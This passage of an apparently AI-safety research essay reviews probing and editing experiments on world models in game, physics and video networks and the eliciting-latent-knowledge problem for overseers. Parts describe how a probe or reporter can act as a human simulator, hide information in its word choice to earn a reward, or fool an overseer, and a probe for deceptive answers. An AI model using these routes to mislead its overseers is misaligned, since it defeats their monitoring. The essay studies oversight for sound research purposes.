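*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The network records whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. If it stores +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", then +1 means a black piece when black is to move and a white piece when white is to move. Recovering the colour requires multiplying the stored number by another that changes sign every turn, and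 a linear probe can't do that because it only computes a weighted sum. With "mine", "theirs" and "empty" as the categories, linear probes were right on more than 99% of squares. An overseer who had tried only black and white would have missed that a linear probe could read the board.

This also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" or "theirs" to the activations and got 0.10 errors on average, about the same as the gradient method. This worked only when they added it in enough layers.

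Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited one layer at a time and found that high probe accuracy in a layer doesn't mean that edits there will work. Linear probes were most accurate in the last three layers, at 99.5%, yet editing the board representation in the last two had no effect on the predicted moves. Edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Probes could also read the board from a single-layer network, and about 95% of its predicted moves were legal, but editing its board representation didn't change its predictions in the right way.

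The decline late in the game probably occurs because most of the few remaining squares are legal moves, so a network can often predict well without using the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. Their edits, made in many layers, still worked in late positions, so the network probably uses both a shortcut and the board.

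Edits could also fail because they miss a second copy of the fact in the network. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested for this by erasing the board directions after the fifth layer and fitting new linear probes. It reports that accuracy dropped from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three categories. There was therefore no second linear copy at that depth, although a nonlinear one remains possible.

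Later experiments extended the work to other games and larger models. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each network on two games with different rules. Probes fitted to one game could be used to edit the network's representation of the board in the other nearly as well as that game's own probes, so the network seems to store both boards in a shared format.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, some with 7 billion parameters. With enough training games, fewer than 0.1% of the predicted moves were illegal. They aligned the activations of pairs of models and found them very similar, which they consider stronger evidence for a learned board than the earlier probes. But they didn't edit the activations, so they didn't test whether the models use a board. The models they compared had trained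 on only 20,000 games, and 27% to 38% of their top predictions on random games were illegal. Networks that process the same moves could have similar activations without representing the board accurately.

### Changing the world instead of the network

Othello is an unusually favourable case because the legal moves depend on the whole board. To find out how much this matters, Brodjian and colleagues changed the world that produced the data while keeping the network and its training almost the same. Every network had eight blocks, 512 activations per position and about 25 million parameters.

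They made three simpler versions of Othello. In the first, players may place a piece next to any of their own, and trapped pieces still change colour. The second has the same placement rule, but pieces never change colour. The third uses Othello's standard placement rule, again without colour changes. In this version, each square gets the same colour in every game, forming a checkerboard, and only the order of moves differs.

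They also built Rayworld, which is closer to video. Two discs move at constant speed across a flat area, and an observer at one edge looks out through a fan of 128 rays. Each ray returns the brightness of the first disc it hits, or zero if there is none, so a frame is a single row of 128 pixels. The frame shows distance only indirectly, since a nearer disc covers more pixels and can hide the other one. The network has to predict the next row from the earlier ones. An edit moves one disc to a new place, and the simulator supplies the frame that should follow.

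Let z be the activations, s\* the new scene state and z\* the edited activations. The three editors work as follows:

- **Minimal shift.** z\* = z + α·W⁺(s\* − ŝ). Here ŝ is the linear probe's current reading, and W⁺ (the pseudoinverse of the probe's weights) gives the smallest change in the activations that produces the wanted change in the reading. With α = 1, the probe reads exactly s\*.
- **Gradient steering.** Repeat z ← z − η·∇L a hundred times, where L is the difference between a nonlinear probe's reading and s\*, and η is the step size. The editor does this at one layer and again at later ones, as in the original Othello experiment.
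- **Inverse map.** z\* = g(s\*). A small network g learns to predict the activations from the scene state, and its prediction replaces the activations at one layer.

None of them trains on the outputs that the edits should produce. To score an edit, Brodjian and colleagues look only at the pixels or squares that it should change. Let d₀ be the error of the edited prediction measured against the unedited world, and d₁ its error measured against the edited world. Then

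Edit Index = (d₀ − d₁) / (d₀ + d₁)

The index is +1 if the prediction matches the edited world and −1 if it still matches the old one. An edit succeeds only if the index is at least +0.4, which means the prediction is more than twice as close to the edited world as to the old one. The error over the whole output must also fall by at least a quarter, so an edit that moves a disc but ruins the rest of the frame doesn't count.

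In the table, a probe score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a constant guess. The last three columns give the Edit Index.

| World | Linear probe, trained network | Linear probe, untrained network | Minimal shift | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.98 | 0.58 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Othello, adjacent placement | 0.95 | 0.67 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
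| Othello, adjacent placement, fixed colours | 0.99 | 0.58 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Othello, standard placement, fixed colours | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Standard Rayworld | 0.87 | 0.74 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
| Rayworld with vanishing discs | 0.91 | 0.61 | +0.02 | −0.09 | +0.51 |

Probes read the scene state well in every row, but all three editors succeed only in standard Othello. In the checkerboard game, decoding is perfect even in an untrained network, because which squares are full determines their colours. An edit has nothing to change there, because training doesn't require the network to represent colour separately and the games include no examples of what would follow from a piece of the wrong colour.

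In the game with adjacent placement and fixed colours, by contrast, legal moves depend on colour, so the network must use that information in some form, yet all three editors failed. When the researchers fitted the inverse map only to positions after move 20, it scored +0.86 there. It also worked at nearby even-numbered moves but failed at odd-numbered ones, when the other player is to move. An edit can therefore fail because of the editor, so a failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one.

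In Rayworld, the minimal shift changed the probe's reading to exactly the new position, but the disc in the predicted frame didn't move. The later layers evidently don't use the direction that is best for reading the position when they draw the disc.

### A picture of the next frame instead of a map

Brodjian and colleagues think these edits fail because the Rayworld network predicts the next frame from recent ones without forming a map of the discs, whereas the Othello network does form a map of the board.

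Experiments at different depths support this account. In standard Othello, the inverse map succeeded only after the fourth and fifth blocks. The network had gathered most of what it needed from the earlier moves by then, since preventing the last two blocks from attending to those moves raised the prediction loss by only 0.013 nats. The Rayworld network has no such narrow stage. When the researchers passed its activations directly to the output layer, a rough version of the next frame appeared after the third block and most of the final frame after the fifth. The inverse map began to work at about the same depth, so it probably works by writing a partly formed version of the next frame into the activations.

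This makes the inverse map's +0.59 poor evidence for an internal map of the discs. The discs' positions determine the picture, and a small network can learn to draw it from them. A separate network of the same size, which learned to draw frames from the scene state without the generator, scored +0.61 on its own frames. The inverse map shows that someone can control the generator by specifying positions, but not that the generator represents positions in a form it uses.

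If the network works with pictures, edits should work better when the probe describes a disc by how it looks. To test this, the researchers sorted positions into categories by the disc's width and place in the row of pixels. In a version with larger discs and only five rays, the minimal shift then reached +0.51 and gradient steering +0.60. But part of the improvement came from using categories at all. With eight rays, dividing the floor into an ordinary grid raised gradient steering from −0.07 to between +0.35 and +0.39, while categories based on appearance raised it to +0.59.

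A more direct test changed what the network had to predict. With a fixed viewpoint, the causal state (the smallest summary of the past that allows the best prediction) may leave out much of the simulator's state. Brodjian and colleagues therefore rendered each frame from a different viewpoint and withheld the next viewpoint until the network had computed a set of activations. In one version, the network then had to draw the next frame from those activations alone. In another, it could look back at the whole history after receiving the viewpoint.

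| Training | Minimal shift | Gradient steering |
|---|---|---|
| 8 rays, fixed viewpoint | +0.21 | −0.07 |
| 8 rays, viewpoint withheld, latest activations only | +0.55 | +0.42 |
| 8 rays, viewpoint withheld, whole history available | −0.79 | −0.61 |
| 128 rays, fixed viewpoint | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| 128 rays, viewpoint withheld, latest activations only | +0.20 | +0.14 |

With eight rays, both edits went from failure to success, as the theory predicted. The gain disappeared when the network had access to the history, because it could then compute its prediction from the old frames after receiving the viewpoint. Showing five fixed viewpoints at once didn't help either, although it made the positions easier to decode. The gain seems to depend on having to prepare for a view that is not yet known. With 128 rays, the edits improved but still failed. The experiments also didn't include a fixed-viewpoint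 network with the same restriction on access to old frames, so the restriction alone may explain part of the gain.

Most video generators resemble the version with access to the whole history, since attention connects every part of a clip. Training on footage from moving cameras may therefore not be enough to give them a scene state that probes can edit. Another option is to train on the state itself. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) reports that this made edits more successful in models that solve Rubik's cubes, but the true state must be known during training.

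### Reading without editing

A probe can be useful to an overseer even if the generator doesn't use the information the probe reads. The owner of the SmartVault, for example, wants to know where the diamond is and doesn't need to change its predicted location by editing activations. In standard Rayworld, the linear probe estimates the discs' positions and speeds well, whatever the later layers do with them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that distinguishes truthful from deceptive answers in a language model. Many of the features the probe relied on were signs of the behaviour rather than causes of it, but they can still warn an overseer of deception.

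In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) tried this kind of reading on the original Othello network. Linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves and identify which rule a move had broken. A simpler detector, which needed no labelled violations, measured only how far the activations moved from one turn to the next. Its AUC was 0.68, or about 0.75 after a sparse autoencoder re-encoded the activations as a small number of active features. They leave open whether changing these signals would change the network's moves.

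Use still matters to an overseer, because it affects how far a reading can be trusted in unfamiliar situations. If the output depends on a fact, training penalises the network for getting it wrong, whereas a by-product can drift without any cost. The bracket models fit this pattern. On strings longer or more deeply nested than those in training, attention still went almost entirely to the right bracket. The probes for depth and for the distance between brackets kept the values roughly in order, but their R² fell below zero. (The comparison isn't perfectly even, since the researchers read attention directly and had to fit probes for the other two.)

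A fact that the network doesn't use may also be just the visible input in another form. In all but one of the main versions of Rayworld, a nonlinear probe read the scene almost as well from an untrained network as from a trained one. The exception was the version in which discs could vanish for up to 12 frames, where the probe scored 0.87 on the untrained network and 0.98 on the trained one. A vanished disc will reappear, so the network has to keep track of it while it is out of sight. This is the most encouraging result here for an overseer, although probe-based edits failed in this version too. But the score also covers frames in which both discs are visible, so it doesn't show how accurately the probe reads a hidden disc.

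In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) uses experiments on larger language models to argue that monitoring may become possible well before control. The experiments tested six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages of training. After 1,000 training steps, linear probes read the chosen facts with an AUC of at least 0.99. Yet pushing the activations in the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage.

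That supports the warning against inferring control from a good probe, but it is weaker support for monitoring. Early in training, the largest model's answers were barely better than guesses (AUC 0.52), so the probes may have read something that was easy to find in the prompt. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) likewise found that some quantities could be decoded accurately from a transformer before any training. Xun also edited only one layer, while the Othello experiments often needed edits to several.

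### Edits that last one step

The edits in Othello and Rayworld concern the next move or frame. Only the history carries over to the next step, so an edit is soon lost. In 32 Rayworld cases, the inverse map's index was +0.61 on the edited frame but −0.63 one frame later, when the disc was largely back on its old path. Brodjian and colleagues could make an edit last by calculating where the disc would have been in earlier frames and having the network redraw them. This is possible because motion in Rayworld, unlike a theft, is simple and reversible.

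Liu and Chen (2026) argue in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* that an edit to a world model should lead to the intended sequence of events as well as change the immediate reading. By that standard, even the Othello edits are incomplete evidence. They show that the network uses its representation of the board to choose the next move, but not that it would keep track of a changed piece correctly for the rest of the game.

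The networks are also tiny compared with current generators, and all those in Brodjian and colleagues' main comparison have the same number of layers. Diffusion models may behave differently, since they revise a whole picture or clip many times. The edits to layout in Stable Diffusion and to rolling direction in video generators show that some scene facts can be edited in diffusion models too. But no simulator gives the exact right output for an edited photograph or film, so those experiments can't measure success as precisely as experiments on board games can.

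## Testing whether the internal model is consistent

A successful edit shows that a generator uses a fact in one situation, for one step. An overseer also needs the generator to represent a situation the same way regardless of which events led to it, even when the situation is unfamiliar. Researchers can test much of this by comparing the generator's outputs across situations, without looking at its activations.

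### Legal moves without a board

Many studies of game-playing networks measure how often the predicted move is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of Connect-4 to show that this measure can reveal little about whether a model has learned the game. Players take turns dropping disks into seven columns until the grid is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is already full. A model that picked one of the seven columns at random would therefore still make mostly legal moves.

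In a grid with 1,000 rows, each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 disks, and only one of those 1,001 counts fills the column. If all combinations count equally, the share of boards with none of the seven columns full is (1,000/1,001)⁷, or 99.3%. The random model therefore makes a legal move in over 99% of states, although it contains no information about the board.

Telling two states apart can require a long sequence of moves. For example, two boards might differ only in one column, which holds 10 disks on the first board and 20 on the second. A player can drop 981 more disks into that column on the first board but not on the second, and no shorter sequence separates the two. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, guarantees that some sequence separates any two states that really differ, as long as the world has finitely many states and fixed rules.

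Vafa and colleagues derive two tests from this. The compression test takes two pasts that lead to the same state, samples continuations from the model after one, and checks whether the model also allows them after the other. The model allows a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%. The distinction test takes two pasts that lead to different states and looks at the continuations that are possible after only one of them. Recall is the share of these that the model also allows after only that one. Precision is the share of continuations the model allows after only one past that are in fact possible after only that one. The random Connect-4 model passes the compression test because it allows every continuation, but its recall is 0.

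Together, the tests check whether a model sorts pasts into the right causal states, the groups of pasts that have the same possible futures.

### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to networks that give driving directions. They started from records of Manhattan taxi rides and a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, one per street. One network learned from the shortest routes, a second from routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

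| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first two networks fail both new tests, and the third passes the compression test for only half of the states. Yet by the usual measures, all three seem to have learned the map. Nearly every next turn is legal, and a linear probe can read the current intersection from the last layer. For new pairs of start and destination, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

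The compression test is strict, so low scores may make a network look worse than it is. A single mismatch in 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure. If each continuation had 40 turns and the network treated the two pasts alike at 99.9% of turns, it would match on all 1,200 turns, and so pass, only about 30% of the time. When the researchers compared only the next turn, the network trained on random walks scored 100%.

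Even so, two further experiments suggest that the inconsistency is real. In one, a program reconstructed a street map from 6,400 routes generated by the network trained on random walks. The program kept the real intersections and added a false street only when it couldn't explain a route otherwise. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. When the researchers instead put random mistakes into correct routes at the same rate, the map came out much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes are not just random errors added to a correct map.

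The other experiment introduced detours. At each turn, with a set probability, the researchers replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
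| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The first two networks plan well only while they stay on the kind of route they trained on. An overseer reading their probes would have had no warning of this, because the probes identified the right intersection over 90% of the time on ordinary routes.

### Random and purposeful training data

The detour results support a common reply to such failures, that the training data were too narrow. Shortest routes never go around the block, so a network can predict them without representing what would happen if a driver did. Random walks include such cases. The network trained on random walks also had about 30 times as many examples as the one trained on shortest routes, and far more parameters. But the network trained on routes with traffic was just as large and had 31 million examples, and it did no better than the shortest-route network, so variety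 seems to matter more than size here.

Othello gives the same result. Vafa and colleagues tested the two networks from the original Othello study. The network trained on random legal games scored at least 0.98 on every test, while the one trained on tournament games scored 0.00 for compression and 0.27 for distinction recall. When a random legal move replaced one move in ten, 97% of the random-game network's games stayed legal, compared with 5% of the tournament network's. The successful edits to the board in Othello therefore come from a network with unusually favourable training data.

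Training on random games is not enough to give a network a consistent internal model of chess. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks, each with 86 million parameters, on random games or on games between people or chess programs. With the largest collections, 99.75% to 99.98% of the predicted moves were legal. The researchers then had each network play black against an opponent that tries to make it play an illegal move. On each turn, the opponent picks the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. The attack succeeds if the network plays even one illegal move.

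The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against two networks trained with standard next-token prediction. In the first two columns, the games begin with moves from each network's training set.

| How white chooses its moves | Trained on 10 million random games | Trained on 16 million human games | The same network after 60 random opening moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 67% | 11% | 50% |
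| The move the network finds most likely | 17% | 29% | 35% |
| To provoke an illegal reply | 97% | about 39% | 86% |

All 24 networks sometimes made illegal moves. The network trained on human games looks much more reliable than the one trained on random games, but only in familiar positions. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that training on good games concentrates the predictions on a few strong moves and keeps play close to the training games. Some networks also became very unreliable after move 150, where the longest training games ended, even though the rules stay the same.

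The board probes gave a more encouraging result for an overseer. In another attack, white chose the moves that most increased the error of a linear probe of the board. When the network trained on human games then made an illegal move, 81% of the time the move was also illegal on the board the probe decoded. An overseer who checked those moves against that board would have caught the mistakes.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards their probes read from chess networks have little causal influence on the moves. But they probed only the last layer. In Othello networks, edits to the internal board also had no effect in the last layers, but they worked well in the middle layers. The chess networks may therefore still use a board earlier in the computation.

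### Does a model of orbits contain gravity?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test consistency in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by giving a trained network a new task. When several rules fit a few examples, a learner tends towards some kinds of rule over others, which is called its inductive bias. A network that contains a world model should tend towards rules that depend on the state of that world.

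They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions, and its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses to them. Newton's theory goes further, because the masses and positions also give the force between a planet and its sun:

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the network further on a small share of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 other systems and had a program search for a formula that described its predictions. In five samples of systems, the program found five different formulas, three of which depended on only one of the masses and not on distance. The program found Newton's formula every time when it was applied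 to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

The strange formulas show that the network predicted orbits well but did not generalise as Newton's law would. They are not evidence that the network contains five laws of gravity, because such a program returns some formula even when the errors are unsystematic.

In the same paper, networks were trained to predict Othello moves and then trained further to output the board. They often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the right one. Across five types of network, boards with the same legal moves got more similar predictions on new tasks than boards with different legal moves. The networks apparently keep the distinctions that their original training rewarded and blur others. The danger for an overseer is that a network could blur a fact that has no effect on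 its next output.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure with orbits to the format of the data. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with no built-in information about which tokens stood for neighbouring places. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the tokens' vectors with an R² of only 0.86, too imprecise for calculating distances well.

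Liu and colleagues gave their own networks continuous coordinates instead. They also added noise to the past positions during training, which made the networks less sensitive to their own earlier errors. How accurately a linear probe could read the force and the dimensions of the ellipse then depended on how many past positions a network received. With two, the R² was about 0.999 for force and 0.9 for the ellipse. With 100, it was about 0.9 for force and 0.998 for the ellipse. The longer history also gave better predictions.

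An overseer who probed the second network only for force might take the probe's score of 0.9 as good evidence that the network calculates gravity, when it probably fits ellipses. The two methods give the same forecasts for ordinary orbits, but a forecast based on an ellipse would fail if a passing star pulled the planet off its path. Liu and colleagues used a simpler setting than the original, with one planet and a fixed strength of gravity. They also relied on probes, so their results show which quantities are easy to read in each network but not which ones it uses.

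### Video outside the training range

Kang, Yue and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on video in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024). They trained small diffusion models from scratch on videos of simulated balls that rolled, collided or flew through the air. Each model received three frames, enough to work out the balls' speeds, and generated the rest of the video.

For rolling balls within the training range, a model with 310 million parameters had an average velocity error of 0.012. Measuring the simulator's own videos in the same way gave an error of 0.010, so the model was almost as accurate as the simulator. For sizes and speeds outside the range, the model's error was 0.427, and neither more data nor a larger model reliably reduced it. The models seemed to imitate the most similar training example. For instance, after training on fast balls moving both left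 and right, a model could generate a slow ball that reversed direction for no physical reason.

The models did better with new combinations of familiar objects. When the researchers raised the number of combinations in training from 6 to 60, and the number of training videos from 600,000 to 6 million, the share of generated videos of unseen combinations that were implausible fell from 67% to 10%.

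Imitation of the nearest example doesn't explain every failure. In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) asked three open video generators for scenes with particular physical values, then measured those values in the videos. For example, they asked CogVideoX-5B for a ball thrown under different strengths of gravity. Where they could track the ball, gravity hardly changed with the request. It depended on the random noise from which generation started, and the same noise gave nearly the same wrong value each time. They found this pattern in two of the three generators. Their scenes were simple computer drawings, which are probably rare in the training footage, so ordinary scenes might give better results. Still, an overseer who accurately measures gravity in one clip may learn little about the next clip from the same prompt.

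In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) in effect ran a distinction test on current video generators. They made 300 pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes. For example, a box might rest a few millimetres short of the point where it would fall off a table in one picture, and a few millimetres past it in the other. A model passes a pair only if it generates the right outcome for both pictures, which random choice would achieve 25% of the time. The best of 11 models, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, averaged 18.3% over real and simulated scenes.

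A model can score below chance because it fails whenever it generates the same outcome for both pictures or its video is unclear. When the researchers moved objects by the same distance without crossing the critical point, the video models changed their predicted outcome about as often as when the object did cross it. A vision-language model, which answered in words from the same pictures, changed its answer for 61% of the steps that crossed the point and 15% of the others. The pictures therefore contain enough information to predict the outcome, at least much of the time.

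When Luo and colleagues put the correct outcome in the prompt, the best score rose to 73.7%, so the models have more trouble determining the outcome than drawing it. The experiment tested only the generated videos, so the models' activations might still encode the box's position more precisely than the videos show.

Larger sets of measurements also show many errors in current generators. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 40 phenomena, including pendulum periods, reflections and melting ice. The best model scored 57.76 out of 100.

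### Knowing the law, finding the state, carrying it forward

A generator can produce an incorrect video even if it has learned the relevant law. Li, Wang and colleagues separate three abilities in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026): following the law of motion, inferring the present state from the picture, and carrying that state forward in time.

They adapted six image-to-video generators by training a small number of extra weights on 5,206 simulated videos. Each video shows a lamp hanging from a ceiling shaken by an earthquake. The training used the generators' usual objective, with no term for physics. An adapted generator produces 12 seconds of video in two-second pieces. It generates the first piece from a single frame and each later piece from the last two seconds of its own output.

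The most demanding test concerns how long a swing takes. In the simplest theory of the pendulum, wide and narrow swings take equally long. In reality, wide ones take slightly longer:

T ≈ T₀·(1 + θ²/16 + …)

Here θ is the widest angle of the swing, in radians, and T₀ is the period of very small swings. The period grows by 7.1% as the widest angle increases from 10 to 60 degrees. The training videos showed little of this growth because most swings were small. The difference between the exact motion and the motion predicted by the simple theory made up only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement.

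Li and colleagues released the lamp at angles of up to 60 degrees, with the ceiling still. Given two seconds of a correct swing, five of the six generators reproduced the longer periods at both 45 and 60 degrees, while the sixth, SANA-Video, did so only at 45. The generators could have copied the period from those two seconds, so the researchers substituted a false swing whose period didn't depend on the angle. Most of the effect remained, which means it came largely from the generators themselves.

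Only Wan reproduced the effect from a single frame, and only in three of four runs with different starting noise. In HunyuanVideo's output, the lamp stayed still when released at 60 degrees. HunyuanVideo had made the lamp swing correctly when given two seconds of motion, so it had learned the law, but it failed to infer from an unfamiliar pose that the lamp was free and about to fall.

This may also explain some of the poor scores that Luo and colleagues report, since their models saw only one frame. A generator might follow the laws of falling and balance quite well and still misjudge whether the box is past the critical point.

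Carrying the state forward caused further errors. Because the generators restart every two seconds from their own frames, a small mistake in the lamp's position or speed passes into the next piece. When the researchers supplied the true frames at each restart, the horizontal error after the first two seconds fell by 61% to 76%. When they supplied a still picture of the correct pose instead, the errors grew about tenfold.

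Sudden events were harder still. In a version where a block rocks and hits the floor, the generated block lost about a third as much speed at each impact as it should have. *Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark of video models, likewise found that they did worse when the result of one event affects the next, such as a fall that ends in a collision, than when a single law governs the whole clip.

Some of these weaknesses did not show up in accuracy on ordinary cases. Li and colleagues trained two further networks from scratch on the same videos. Their errors on ordinary cases were about half of Wan's, and given two seconds of motion, they too reproduced the longer periods. But from a single frame at 45 or 60 degrees, neither could keep the lamp's shape. In a scene with three hanging objects, both merged the objects into one, whereas all six adapted generators kept them separate.

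Most of the adapted generators also handled pendulums longer and shorter than any in the training videos, without reverting to the periods of the nearest training lengths. Kang and colleagues had found the opposite in their small models. The difference may come from the varied footage the larger generators were trained on before adaptation. However, none of the six could produce a normal swing before adaptation, so the experiment shows what they can learn from a few thousand examples, not what they contained originally. It also measures only their videos and doesn't probe the generators for the lamp's angle or speed.

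### What inconsistency costs an overseer

A probe can at best recover the state the generator has inferred. If HunyuanVideo treats the released lamp as fixed in place, a perfect probe of the lamp's speed would read zero, which matches the video even though a real lamp would move. If the inferred state drifts as a forecast goes on, the probe's readings drift with it, even if every frame looks sharp. If a network switches to a different shortcut in unfamiliar situations, a probe fitted on familiar ones may be inaccurate there.

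Inconsistency can also help an overseer. In the chess networks, the probe often recovered the correct board when the network's move was wrong. But a reading that is more accurate than the output in one kind of case may be less accurate in another.

Rare errors matter more in the SmartVault, because its search goes through many plans and keeps the ones that look good. Suppose it considers 10,000 plans, of which 100 protect the diamond, and the readout is right about all of these but wrong about 1% of the others. Then 199 plans pass and 99 of them lose the diamond, so a readout that is 99% accurate lets through almost as many bad plans as good ones. A search can also drift towards unusual plans, where errors are more common, much as the chess opponent drew out illegal replies that random play would rarely have provoked.

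An overseer could apply the compression test to the readout. If two plans differ only in the order in which the vault tests two alarms, the diamond should be in the same place after both. Different readings would mean there was an error, even if nobody knew where the diamond was. Matching readings would be much weaker evidence that the readout is accurate, because a human simulator, which answers from the visible footage, would also give the same answer twice.

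## Using a readout to learn facts the overseer cannot see

The owner of the SmartVault can fit a probe only on cases where somebody knows whether the diamond is there, but needs it for cases where nobody does. Researchers can imitate this problem by keeping known answers out of the probe's training and using them only to score it. Most experiments of this kind use language models.

### Why correct labels can teach the wrong fact

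Suppose a predictor's activations include two numbers. One, d, is 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it is gone. The other, v, is 3 if the footage shows a diamond and 0 if it does not. The two agree in every case that people can label. A linear probe that computes w₁d + w₂v therefore fits all the labels perfectly whenever

w₁ + 3w₂ = 1

Many pairs of weights satisfy this. The usual penalty on large weights selects the pair with the smallest w₁² + w₂², which is w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3. If a photograph hides a theft, d is 0 and v is 3, so the probe outputs 0.9, indicating that the diamond is almost certainly there. The predictor represents the theft, but the probe fails to detect it and acts as a small human simulator, because v varies over a larger range than d.

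In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for training methods that would avoid this outcome. Its *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals, 32 of which won between $5,000 and $20,000, and gives a counterexample to each main type of proposal.

Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's activations change. A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same, so this reward should count against it. But a reporter could list the situations a person would consider possible given the footage, and use the activations as a source of randomness to pick one. Its answers would vary without giving the owner any information about the diamond.

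Others suggested rewarding answers that help a second AI, for instance to guess the predictor's activations. A reporter could earn this reward by hiding information in its choice of words. Limiting it to short, consistent answers makes that harder, but it could still encode information in its answers to questions that the footage leaves open, such as whether someone has tampered with the camera.

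Another proposal is to penalise a readout during training for suddenly changing its answer between similar situations. Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the untouched room. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the second, and so on, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are nearly identical, so a direct translator, which answers from what the predictor represents, would describe them in nearly the same way, while a human simulator would suddenly change its answer from "gone" to "present". However, it is hard to measure how similar two situations are. If the predictor stores sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its activations but greatly changes what they represent, and the penalty could then count against the direct translator.

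Training could also require reporters to use as few activations as possible, or to work from a compressed version of them. But predicting what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than finding out what is true, and a compressor could simulate a person and keep only that person's conclusions. The Alignment Research Center expects that in practice the best compressor would translate directly in some places and imitate people in others. These counterexamples show that the methods can fail, but not how often they would.

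Even a reporter that only translates needs a dictionary linking words such as "diamond" to patterns of activations, and the human answers are the only check on that dictionary. A large network has so many patterns that a flexible reporter can find a dictionary that makes almost any set of answers come out true. If people have labelled some cases wrongly, a wrong dictionary can even fit better than the right one. Testing on held-out cases removes accidental matches, but it can't distinguish between two dictionaries that differ only on cases nobody has labelled. Evidence about how the network uses a pattern, such as a successful edit, would help to show which pattern matches the word. Even with the right dictionary, the reporter would repeat any mistake the predictor had made about the vault.

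### Searching without labels

If human labels are the problem, one response is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a direction in the activations that behaves as truth should. They turned each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded a language model's activations for both. From each group they subtracted its average, so that a probe could not simply detect the last word. They then fitted a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "yes" text and p⁻ for the "no" text, by minimising

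[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The right-hand term stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for a tendency to favour one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. The method doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored the probe using whichever choice gave the higher accuracy. They also put wrongly answered questions before the real one to mislead the models. This clearly lowered the accuracy of only one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

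The method relies on few other features being as consistent as truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that every yes-or-no feature of a question is equally consistent. Let h be 1 if the question has some such feature, for example an even number of letters, and 0 if it doesn't. Set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The left-hand term becomes (h − h)² = 0, and the right-hand term is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0. A probe that detects whether the number of letters is even therefore gets a perfect score.

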